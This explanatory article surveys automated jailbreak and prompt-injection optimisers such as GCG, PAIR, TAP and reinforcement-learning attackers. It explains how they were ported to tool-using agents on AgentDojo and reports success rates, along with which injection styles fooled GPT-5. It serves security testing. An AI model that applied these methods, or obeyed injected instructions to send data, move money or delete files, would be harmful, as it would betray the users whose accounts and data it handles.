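# Adapting published jailbreak and prompt-injection optimisers to unfamiliar AI systems

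## What is an attack optimiser, and what does it need from its target?

An attack optimiser is a program that automatically searches for text that makes an AI system misbehave. It writes candidate texts, tries them on the system under attack (the target), scores the results and builds new candidates from the texts that scored best. Researchers began publishing these programs in large numbers in 2023, and designed most of them to attack chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Security testers now also want to use them on agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as email, a calendar or a bank's payment system.

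Moving an optimiser from a chatbot to an agent changes the goal of its search and often the feedback available to it. Some published methods need the target's weights, while others need only the text of its replies. An outsider who plants an instruction to send money in the inbox an agent reads may never see a reply, only whether the money arrives. A tester therefore has to know what information an optimiser needs from its target before asking whether it will work on another system.

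### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is normally the user, who types to the model and wants content that its safety training should have blocked. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker's text competes with someone else's instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application to override its developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, an email or a document instead of typing them into the application, and an agent fetches them while doing a task for someone else.

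The user is the adversary in a jailbreak and the victim in an indirect injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) associates jailbreaks with content that is dangerous to the public, and injections with harm to a specific person, such as leaked private data, deleted files, or emails sent without permission.

Jailbreaks and indirect injections also differ in what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply contains the forbidden material in any wording, and a person or another model has to judge whether it does. An indirect injection against an agent usually succeeds only if the agent takes one particular action, with the right tool and the right arguments. An agent that agrees to the attacker's request but emails the wrong address has not carried out the attack. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes this as the main obstacle to reusing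 jailbreak optimisers, because raising the probability of a compliant reply does not guarantee the correct tool call.

### What an agent reads

A language model takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The developer supplies a *system prompt*, which sets out the agent's role, and *tool schemas*, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The user adds a task. The model then reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or a stopping condition ends the run.

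Suppose a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The agent calls its calendar tool, which returns the event's record, including a description that the organiser wrote. Before the model processes this text, a *chat template* joins the system prompt, the tool schemas, the user's question and the tool's result into one token sequence, with special marker tokens at the boundaries. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers separate the developer's rules from the organiser's description. The model has no separate channel for data, and its attention mechanism handles the rules and the description in the same way, so it may follow an instruction in the description.

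The attacker controls only a small part of that sequence. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment in which a single task can involve up to 7,000 tokens of data and 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions. The attacker's text might be a few dozen tokens somewhere in the middle. But the surrounding text already contains the names of the tools and the format for calling them, so the injection can direct the model to that information instead of supplying it.

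### Five parts

An attack optimiser has five parts, and a tester can replace each separately. The *objective* defines what the attacker wants from the target. The *proposer* writes new candidates. The *score* turns the target's reaction into a number, the *selection rule* determines which candidates go into the next round, and the *budget* caps how often the optimiser may call the target. Nasr and colleagues describe the same loop in four steps and regard it as the common structure of most adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a particular defence.

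Not every published attack has such a loop. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks partly by whether the search uses the target's responses, and several of its categories contain attacks that don't. Some methods write one prompt and stop. PAP, a method that *CRaFT* (2026) uses for comparison, has a model rewrite each request from a fixed persuasive template and sends five versions to the target. It has a proposer and a budget, but the target's responses don't affect what the proposer writes next.

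Hofer and colleagues state the objective for a single test case as follows, where the search runs over every possible choice of `x_adv`:

`x* = argmax P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))`

- `x_fixed` is the part of the input that the attacker cannot change: the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions.
- `x_adv` is the attacker's text.
- `C` is the composition function, which puts the attacker's text in its place within the rest, for example inside the body of an email that the agent will retrieve.
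- `y*` is the output that the attacker wants from the model.
- `P` is the probability that the target model gives to that output after reading the combined input.
- `x*` is the attacker's text for which this probability is highest.

In a chatbot jailbreak, `C` only appends tokens to the user's own message. In an attack on an agent, `C` covers every step that turns a planted email into part of the token sequence, including the tool that reads the email and the template that formats it. Changing any of these steps changes the optimisation problem, even if the model stays the same.

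The formula also has a *task-universal* version, for an attacker who does not know what the user will ask. This version sums the probabilities over a collection of test cases, each with its own `x_fixed` and `y*`, and the optimiser searches for one attack text that does well across the collection.

Many outputs could achieve the attacker's goal, but the formula specifies only one, so a real optimiser has to pick a convenient stand-in. The formula also requires a measurement of `P`, which is rarely available in practice. The main families of optimiser differ mostly in what they use instead.

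### Searching with gradients

The best-known white-box method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues published for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output.

GCG appends a short string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to open its reply with a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. Zou and colleagues chose this opening as their stand-in for `y*` because a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it is only one of many acceptable answers and would tie the string to one request. A single word of agreement is too weak because a string could make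 it likely by changing the subject. The search tries to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target sentence's probability. That probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

Trying every change is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a string of 20, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token. GCG uses the gradient as a cheap forecast of which changes are worth a try. One round runs like this:

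1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the string, and list for each position the *k* replacements that should lower the loss most.
2. Draw a batch of single-token replacements at random from these lists.
3. Run the model on each resulting string and measure its loss exactly.
4. Adopt the string with the lowest loss and begin again.

The third step is needed because the forecast can be wrong. The published algorithm takes the best string in the batch without comparing it with the one it replaces, so a round can end with a worse string than it started with. The usual configuration runs 500 rounds of 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations for one short string. To find a universal string, the algorithm starts with one request, adds another each time the string works on all the requests so far, and sums the losses.

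The five parts are easy to identify here, and researchers are still swapping them for alternatives. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies the position of the optimised tokens, allowing them before the request as well as after it. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to agents by using a different target sentence and placing tokens on both sides of the attacker's instruction. Opinions of the gradient are mixed. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable, because text changes in discrete steps and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

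### Searching with probabilities or a population

An attacker without the weights may still see token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return with the text. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that a search needs little else. Its program starts from a string of 25 tokens, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, and keeps the change only if it raises the probability of one chosen word at the start of the reply. It allows up to 10,000 such steps. It also starts harder requests from a string that worked on an easy one, which often shortened the search considerably.

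This random search shares most of its design with GCG, but it proposes changes without using gradients and accepts only those that improve the score. Its weak point is that it needs the target's output probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not use it on Anthropic's Claude models, whose output probabilities were not available. They also noted that two earlier attacks had depended on a setting in OpenAI's interface and stopped working after its behaviour changed.

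Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each generation it selects the better ones, combines pieces of them (crossover) and makes small random changes (mutation). *AutoDAN* (2023) applied a hierarchical form of this to jailbreaks to keep the prompts readable. *CRaFT* ran it with 16 prompts for 100 steps, used a small language model to write the mutations, and classed the method as grey-box, between full access and none. *AutoDAN* reported that its search performed poorly on a Llama 2 model with a strong system prompt, and compared the problem to a vanishing gradient. Selection can achieve little when all the candidates score about equally badly.

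An evolutionary optimiser can use any score, so the access it needs depends on which score the tester chooses. The score can come from token probabilities or from a judge model's ratings of the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations.

### Refinement by an attacker model

A different approach uses a second language model, the *attacker model*, to write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, comments on the failure, and writes a new version.

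In PAIR, only the attacker model keeps the history. The target receives every prompt as a fresh conversation, so each prompt has to work in a single turn. PAIR needs only the target's plain-text replies, not its weights or probabilities. It runs *N* attacker conversations in parallel, each for at most *K* rounds, so it sends at most *N* × *K* queries. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones, and settled on 30 conversations of three rounds, or at most 90 queries.

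Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, turns PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, give each round four steps:

1. *Branch.* The attacker model writes *b* new versions of every surviving prompt.
2. *Prune off-topic versions.* An evaluator model discards any version that no longer asks for what the attacker wants, before it costs a query.
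3. *Query and score.* The target answers the rest, and the evaluator marks each answer from 1 to 10. A mark of 10 ends the search.
4. *Prune to width.* The program keeps the *w* prompts with the highest marks.

The search stops after *d* rounds if nothing has succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues set *b* to 4 and both *w* and *d* to 10, so a round can send the target up to 40 prompts. PAIR is the special case with *b* set to 1 and no pruning.

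When Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching, TAP succeeded much less often. When they removed the off-topic filter, it needed more than twice as many queries and still succeeded somewhat less often. They suggest that without the filter, off-topic prompts can fill the *w* available places and push out all the useful ones. So the filter keeps useful prompts in the search as well as saving queries. Hofer and colleagues left the filter out when they adapted TAP to agents, because they found it ineffective for prompt injection.

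TAP remains a common starting point. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) restates it as beam search, which extends several candidates at once and keeps a fixed number of the best.

### Training the attacker

PAIR and TAP don't change the attacker model's weights, so the model improves only within a conversation and starts over on the next case. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. The attacker model writes a group of candidates, each candidate receives a reward, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write text like the candidates whose rewards were above the group's average.

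In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) set the reward to 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise, and train an attacker model to maximise the average reward over 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. They then use the trained model on 13 benchmarks, with ten candidate injections per test case. The heavy computation happens once, during training, whereas TAP has to search afresh for each case. Chen and colleagues' program, AutoInject, uses reinforcement learning more like a search, training a small model on one pair of user task and attacker's goal at a time, with a limit of 260 evaluations. They also test whether the resulting texts work elsewhere.

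The learning rule needs very little information. Chen and colleagues require only that the attacker can detect whether the injected action took place, though their program can also use a signal that the user's own task succeeded. A reward of 0 or 1 gives the search little guidance, because when every candidate in a group fails, the rewards don't show which came closest. Both teams had to add mechanisms to deal with this.

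The families line up by how much the target must reveal.

| Family | Examples | How it proposes candidates | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | GCG | Token swaps that the gradient favours | Gradients, and therefore the weights |
| Random search | The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues | Random changes to a few tokens | The probability of a chosen output token |
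| Evolutionary search | AutoDAN; the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues | Crossover and mutation | Whatever its score needs: token probabilities or text |
| Refinement by an attacker model | PAIR, TAP | A language model revises earlier attempts | The text of the reply |
| Reinforcement learning | PISmith, AutoInject | A language model that training has altered | An outcome: success or failure |

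A tester who has enough information to run one method in the table can also run those below it, but not necessarily those above it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access (white-box, black-box with probabilities, and black-box with generated text only), and the approach in the table's last row can work with even less than the third. Such limited access is realistic for indirect injection, where the agent's reply goes to the victim rather than the attacker. A system's owner testing it in-house can see far more. Using that extra access is legitimate when the aim is to find weaknesses, but the result then describes an attacker with the same access.

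What the attacker knows is separate from what the optimiser observes. For example, an attacker with access to a model's weights may still not know what its user will ask. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker always knows the agent's prompt templates and tool schemas, and vary only whether the attacker also knows the user's exact task and the state of the environment.

### AgentDojo, a place to run the tests

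To check whether an agent carried out an injected action, a tester needs an environment that the agent's actions can change. AgentDojo simulates four: a Slack account, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage. Each holds made-up data that the agent's tools can read and alter. A *user task* is a legitimate request, such as summarising a day's appointments. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as having a security code sent to an outside address.

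The data contains placeholders, called injection points, where a stranger's text could realistically appear, such as the body of an email. An attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for those placeholders. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded which tool calls each user task requires, so that the injections sit in data the agent will retrieve. A tester learns nothing about the agent from an injection the agent never retrieves.

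AgentDojo creates its test cases by pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment. In the first version, the workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629. The number has since grown, and Chen and colleagues ran 949. Hofer and colleagues selected 80 pairs, so two results reported on AgentDojo may rest on quite different sets of cases.

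Each injection task has a small function that checks the environment after the run to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether the transfer appears in the account's history. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. A second function checks whether the agent completed the user's own task. The result is called *benign utility* when there is no attack and *utility under attack* when there is one.

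Any claim that a system is robust should be reported with how well the system performs its users' tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack. One likely reason is that a weak model fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's, so an agent that cannot operate its email tool, for example, will not leak anything through it.

### Attack success rate and Success@N

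The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo uses checking functions to determine whether an attempt succeeded. For jailbreaks, a judge decides, and the same attack on the same model can get a different ASR from a different judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies, then compared six automatic judges with the majority view. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but labelled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard mislabelled only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, partly because they considered false alarms the worse error. Fang and colleagues reimplemented 30 published jailbreaks and checked each copy against the original paper's definition of success. They used a common judge only to compare attacks with each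 other.

Optimisers and their targets both have random elements, so a real attacker would try more than once. *Success@N* is the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so at least one succeeds in about 18.5% of cases.

That calculation holds only if every case is equally vulnerable. If an attack instead succeeds every time on one case in twenty and never on the others, ASR and Success@4 are both 5%. Together, the two measures show whether an attack works occasionally on many cases or consistently on a few. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues recorded an ASR of 4.5% for TAP when it optimised for each task separately and 4.7% for the task-universal version. Success@4 was about 14% for the per-task version and about 30% for the task-universal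 one.

The 30% figure is possible only if each "attempt" includes repeated trials. Four single trials with an average success rate of 4.7% can break at most 18.8% of cases, even if no two successes fall on the same case. Hofer and colleagues ran the optimiser four times but tested each resulting injection six times, which makes 24 trials per case. Anyone comparing Success@4 between two papers has to check how many trials each attempt includes.

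## How is a jailbreak optimiser changed to attack an agent that uses tools?

Hofer and colleagues moved two jailbreak optimisers, the white-box GCG and the black-box TAP, from chatbots to the simulated agents of AgentDojo. A published attack rewritten in this way is called a *port*. The researchers ran both ports on the same test cases, then checked several of their own design choices by changing one at a time. Some of these checks support their explanations of the results, but others complicate them.

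### Why agreement is not enough

An injection succeeds only if the agent makes a correct tool call, whereas a jailbreak needs only compliant text. In the networking-event example, an attacker who controls the event's description might want the agent to send an email to an outside address. The agent then has to choose the email tool, copy the address exactly, fill in the subject and body, and write the call in a format that its software can run. Some goals take several calls, such as finding a file and then deleting it. AgentDojo does not count an attack as successful if the agent only promises to take these actions.

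Two of the optimiser's five parts, the objective and the score, therefore have to change. The objective must lead to an action, and the score must distinguish an agent that is close to taking the action the attacker wants from one that has ignored the injection. The main change was to the objective for GCG and to the score for TAP.

### The changes to GCG

GCG needs gradients, but AgentDojo normally accesses its models through interfaces that return only text. Hofer and colleagues added a component that runs open models locally, passes their gradients to the optimiser, and formats the conversation correctly for each model family. They built the search on existing code. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) had already adapted GCG to prompt injection in *May I have your Attention?*, though not to agents with tools.

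The optimiser also needs a target output, the `y*` of the formula. Hofer and colleagues use a language model to turn each attacker's goal into a confirmation in plain English, such as a statement that the agent will delete all the files in a directory. They chose this over the tool call itself because a call in JSON, a structured format with strict punctuation, takes many tokens and breaks easily. GCG then searches for tokens that make the confirmation a likely start to the agent's reply. As in the original GCG, the attacker hopes that a model which has begun to comply will continue, but here it has to continue with a tool call.

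They compared the two targets on a reduced set of cases with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The confirmation gave an ASR of about 13%, and the exact call about 5%. Success@4 was much closer, at about 35% and 30%. The attack succeeded at least once on a similar share of cases with either target, so the confirmation mainly made it work more often on those cases.

GCG can sometimes produce an exact output, despite the results of this comparison. Zou and colleagues tested whether GCG could make a chatbot print one prescribed string, averaging 16 tokens. It succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models from 2023. But in that test the optimised tokens made up the whole user message. In an agent's input they sit inside a tool result, after a system prompt, a list of tools and a user's request, all of which make other outputs more likely.

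The port also changes where the optimised tokens go. The original GCG adds its tokens after the user's request. Hofer and colleagues put 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, and leave the instruction itself unchanged. They tested three arrangements of the same 30 tokens on AgentDojo's office workspace:

| Position of the 30 tokens | ASR | Success@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before and 15 after | about 14% | about 35% |
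| All before | about 8% | about 20% |
| All after | about 3% | about 10% |

The arrangement closest to the original method did worst, so a tester who had copied the original in this respect might have concluded that GCG barely works on agents. However, the sample is small, because only 20 of the study's task pairs come from the workspace. The Success@4 figures amount to roughly seven, four and two pairs.

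Another problem is that GCG searches over tokens, but an attacker can only plant text, which the model's tokeniser may divide differently. For example, the search may settle on the adjacent tokens "cal" and "endar". Together they form "calendar", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token, so the model receives a sequence that the search never tried. The port therefore converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens change. It also allows only printable ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation), so that the text survives the JSON or YAML in which tools return their results.

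For the task-universal version, GCG searches for the pair of strings with the lowest average loss over 18 training cases. Zou and colleagues added their training requests one at a time, which they found worked better than optimising for all of them from the start. Each run of the port lasts 800 rounds of 256 candidates, for a total of 204,800, compared with 256,000 in the original.

### The changes to TAP

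TAP does not need gradients, so it was easier to connect to an agent. Hofer and colleagues adapted a jailbreak implementation by Dreadnode, an AI security company, by changing the attacker model's input and the judge's scoring criteria.

After each attempt, the attacker model receives a score, standard advice based on that score, the agent's full reply and a record of any tool calls. The record of tool calls is the important addition because it shows whether the agent ignored the injection, chose the wrong tool, or chose the right tool but got an argument wrong, and each failure calls for a different revision. An outsider would see none of this, so the port is better suited to a tester who has a copy of the agent.

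The judge, GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5), compares the agent's first response with the tool calls that the attacker's goal requires and gives a score from 1 to 10. A correct first step, or a clear commitment to the attacker's goal, earns a high score even if the agent has not finished the task. The original TAP's judge used the same scale to rate how fully a reply answered a harmful request. The port also ends the search once the average score passes a chosen threshold, instead of requiring a 10.

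Hofer and colleagues argue that credit for partial progress gives the search more information than a check of the final state. That is plausible, but results from the original method, TAP, suggest that a finer scale may matter less than it seems. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's ten-point scale with a yes-or-no score in attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, the success rate went from 84% to 86% with almost the same number of queries. This is probably because the attacker model also reads the target's reply, which often shows how close an attempt came. An agent that ignores an injection and finishes the user's task reveals less, so a finer score could help more there.

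The port also drops the filter that removed off-topic prompts, although the original TAP did worse without it. The change of task may explain why the filter did not help with injections. A jailbreak prompt can drift toward a harmless question and get a helpful reply. In the task-universal port, the program inserts the attacker's goal between two generated passages, so the goal cannot drift. In the per-task version, the attacker model writes the whole text, which could drift off topic, but the judge is given the expected tool calls and should score such text low.

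The search is also smaller. It starts from three points, writes three new versions of each surviving text, keeps the best eight and stops after five rounds. This allows about 105 candidates, compared with about 340 under the original settings. The port can try a candidate several times and average the scores, because an agent may respond differently to the same text. It keeps TAP's branching and selection, but so much else has changed that it is arguable whether it is still TAP.

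### How the experiment worked

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four injection tasks by hand from each of AgentDojo's four environments. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gave 80 pairs. For each target, they ran each optimisation method four times per pair and tested each resulting text six times, making 1,920 trials per method.

The task-universal versions trained on 18 pairs from the workspace, banking and Slack environments. The training set excluded the travel environment so that it could be used to test whether an attack text works in an unfamiliar setting. A universal run produces one text for all the pairs, so each universal result is based on only four optimised texts, however many trials follow.

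The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5 with medium reasoning. The authors did not run TAP on Gemma because they found no chat template for serving it that supported tools. GCG needs access to a model's weights, and GPT-5's are private, so they tested GPT-5 with texts that GCG had optimised on the open models. The two baselines were the attacker's goal written as a plain instruction and the same instruction surrounded by random characters.

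### What the ports achieved

| Attack | Attacker model | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, per task | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, task-universal | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| TAP, per task | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP, task-universal | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| GCG, per task | None | 23.0% | Under 1% (text from open models) |
| GCG, task-universal | None | 24.1% | Under 1% (text from open models) |

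With GPT-5 as its attacker model, TAP succeeded nearly twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B, and both beat the baselines. Chen and colleagues, who followed the same protocol, report attack success rates of 11.2% for the plain instruction and 9.7% for the instruction with random text around it.

Success rates varied widely between environments, which the averages don't show. Per-task TAP reached about 67% on Slack, where the plain instruction alone worked about a quarter of the time. The plain instruction also worked in about 20% of banking trials, but almost never in the workspace or travel environments. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the optimisers mostly amplified existing weaknesses. The workspace was the only environment where universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

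On GPT-5, per-task TAP had a Success@4 of about 14%, which means it broke about 11 of the 80 pairs. Its texts worked in roughly a third of the trials on those pairs. Universal TAP had a Success@4 of 30%, or 24 pairs, but its texts worked in only about a sixth of the trials on them. An attacker who gets one try would therefore gain about as much from either version, while a defender who wants to know how many tasks are exposed would learn more from the universal one.

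Qwen3-4B often followed injections that claimed authority or announced that earlier instructions no longer applied, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like ordinary content in the document, or like a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. A filter for commanding language would probably miss these injections.

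GPT-5 also often responded to an injection by asking for more details. Nobody answers in AgentDojo, so the attack fails. Chen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5 and suggest that asking before sensitive actions may be a useful defence. This defence depends on the user, who might approve the action. A low ASR therefore shows that the agent rarely carried out the attack on its own, but some failed attacks may still have influenced it.

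Hofer and colleagues contrast their 45% with the rates above 80% that jailbreak papers often report, and attribute the difference to the difficulty of forcing exact tool calls. Some of the difference comes from how the papers count successes. Mehrotra and colleagues counted a request as jailbroken if the search found any prompt whose reply GPT-4 judged a jailbreak, and GPT-4 was also the judge that guided the search. When they assessed the replies themselves, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 90% to 74%. The AgentDojo study used a stricter test, trying each final text six times and checking the outcome with separate code. Its Success@4 is closer than its ASR to what the jailbreak papers measured.

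TAP was also faster. On a machine with one Nvidia H200 processor, a per-task run took about 0.6 hours on average for TAP and 1.5 hours for GCG. A universal run took 2.4 hours for TAP and 21.9 hours for GCG, which has to process all 18 training cases. Although a universal run takes longer than a per-task run, it saves time across a whole set of tasks. Covering 80 pairs with four runs each would take about 192 hours with per-task TAP and 480 with per-task GCG, whereas four universal runs take about 10 and 88 hours. TAP also requires paid calls to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

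### Unseen tasks and other models

On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP lost little effectiveness when it was transferred from its training tasks to the travel environment. GCG's universal texts lost more, which suggests that they depended more on the particular contexts in training.

Universal TAP's ASR on travel averaged about 21% across its only two target models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B. It was zero on GPT-5, which implies about 42% on Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, but the average combines these two very different results. GPT-5 was no harder to attack on new combinations of tasks within the three training environments, so its resistance appeared only when the whole setting changed. Since universal TAP broke no travel pairs on GPT-5, the 24 pairs it did break must all be among the other 60, which makes Success@4 on GPT-5 about 40% in the training environments.

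The transfer experiment used 20 task pairs and tested GCG texts from Qwen3-4B on seven other models without further optimisation. It included only texts that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the attack success rate on that model is higher than in the main results.

| Target | Per-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
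| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The universal texts did worse on the source model but better on every larger Qwen model, though only slightly better on the Thinking version. A text that has to work across many tasks apparently also depends less on the details of one model.

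Hofer and colleagues attribute the sharp drop outside the Qwen family to differences between families rather than to size. The results do show that size alone does not protect a model, since a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters remained vulnerable. But they do not establish that family explains the drop, because all four models from other families are commercial products from large developers, with their own safety training. Testing a small open model from another family would have helped to separate the effect of family from the effect of that training, but the test did not include Gemma3-4B, which was available.

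The test also covers only GCG's texts, so it doesn't show whether the readable texts that TAP writes against a small model would work on a large one. Earlier results for GCG were better. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised strings on several open models at once and got GPT-4 to comply with 46.9% of harmful requests by trying several strings per request. They also found that long optimisation could reduce transfer, because the string began to fit its source models too closely. The port used one source model and ran for 800 rounds, so its figures are a weak guide to what GCG could achieve if someone designed the attack for transfer.

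### What explains TAP's lead over GCG?

Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method searches. GCG changes one token at a time, and its loss can jump unpredictably after a small change, while TAP can switch from one persuasive strategy to another in a single step. They think the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens.

They tested part of this by replacing the gradient's suggestions with random tokens and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged. On the Slack and workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, the random version reached an ASR of about 33% and a Success@4 of about 67%, compared with about 25% and 50% for the version with gradients. Pandya and colleagues had similarly measured almost identical average loss curves with and without gradient guidance on models trained to resist injections. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that a random search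 matched or beat gradient-based methods on jailbreaks too.

The useful step in GCG seems to be measuring each candidate's loss and keeping the best, which still happens when the candidates are proposed at random. Random characters used without this optimisation did no better than the plain instruction. A tester who can see token probabilities but not the weights might therefore lose little by running the search without gradients.

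Access to the weights may still be useful with a different objective. Pandya and colleagues also built ASTRA, an attack that uses the weights to find tokens that make the model's attention mechanism concentrate on the attacker's instruction, instead of tokens that raise the probability of a chosen reply. They tested it on models protected by SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to ignore instructions inside data. ASTRA succeeded in 75% of cases on a Mistral model and 57% on a Llama 3 model. GCG had almost always failed in tests by SecAlign's developers, though those tests allowed 20 tokens and ASTRA used 25. None of these targets was an agent with tools, but the results suggest that GCG's objective is part of the reason it fails. The difference between the two target outputs in AgentDojo, 13% against 5%, also suggests this.

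The two ports also had different length limits. TAP could write up to 1,000 characters for a single task, while GCG could change only 30 tokens around a fixed instruction. Pandya and colleagues found that both GCG and ASTRA generally did better as the token limit rose from 20 to 35. Debenedetti and colleagues have proposed extending AgentDojo with limits on the length and format of injections. Giving GCG and TAP the same limit would have made their comparison easier to interpret.

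The choice of attacker model made an even larger difference. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, per-task TAP fell from 44.6% to 36.6% on Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues compare the lower figure with 42.5% for AutoInject. Universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, which is less than half of universal GCG's 24.1% and about what the plain instruction achieves. Universal TAP therefore beat universal GCG only with the stronger attacker model, so the advantage of black-box search over gradients depends partly on GPT-5.

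*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections automatically, found in contrast that ASR was similar with three different language models in the optimiser: 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Both results can be right, because the TAP study used a different optimiser and target agent. Perhaps all three models were capable enough for the task, and GPT-5-mini was not.

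GPT-5-mini also refused more often than GPT-5. In Hofer and colleagues' first setup, about 47% of the outcomes they counted for GPT-5-mini were empty texts or written refusals, compared with about 23% in the revised setup. GPT-5-mini sometimes also wrote injections that openly warned the agent not to trust them. The comparison between the two attacker models therefore reflects both their skill and their tendency to refuse. The same problem can distort any test that uses a safety-trained attacker model, because the target looks robust when the optimiser has not produced a real attack. Testers should report refusals separately from attacks that the target resisted.

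TAP's success on Qwen3-4B is weak evidence that its tree search helps. A generic text often worked in the first round, after the program had tried only one or two candidates. The branching and selection had hardly begun by then, so these successes came mostly from GPT-5's ability to write a persuasive injection. A tester could measure how much the search adds by comparing TAP with the same number of texts drawn from GPT-5 without feedback.

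### A judge that approved almost everything

Hofer and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini's judgements with AgentDojo's checking functions. On Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every real success (100% recall), but only 52.3% of the cases it marked as successes were real (its precision). Overall, it was right in 53.1% of cases.

The judge's perfect recall is less impressive because it called nearly every case a success. Since it missed no successes, all its errors were false alarms. These made up 46.9% of all cases and 47.7% of the cases it called successes, so it must have called about 98% of all cases successes. A program that approved every attempt would have done about as well. Selection may partly explain this, since the search had already chosen texts that the judge scored highly.

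On GPT-5, the judge was more useful even though its precision was lower still, at 29.4%. By the same calculation, it rejected about 80% of the attempts, all correctly. Its precision was low because real successes were so rare that even a modest number of false alarms outnumbered them.

The false alarms arise partly because the port uses the judge's scores both to guide the search and to decide when to stop. To guide the search, the judge gives high scores for a first step or a promise. An agent that says it will send the email can therefore end the search before anyone knows whether it does. Stopping early can greatly reduce the success rate. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as TAP's judge, the success rate on GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%, because the weaker judge kept scoring failed attempts as successes and ending the search.

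The AgentDojo port did not fail so badly, but the same search could probably reach a higher ASR with a better stopping rule. A tester who controls the environment could use the judge to guide the search and the checking function to determine when to stop. Hofer and colleagues likewise expect that a better-calibrated judge would make the attack more effective. The judge's errors do not inflate the reported success rates, because those are based only on the checking functions.

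### Limits of the study

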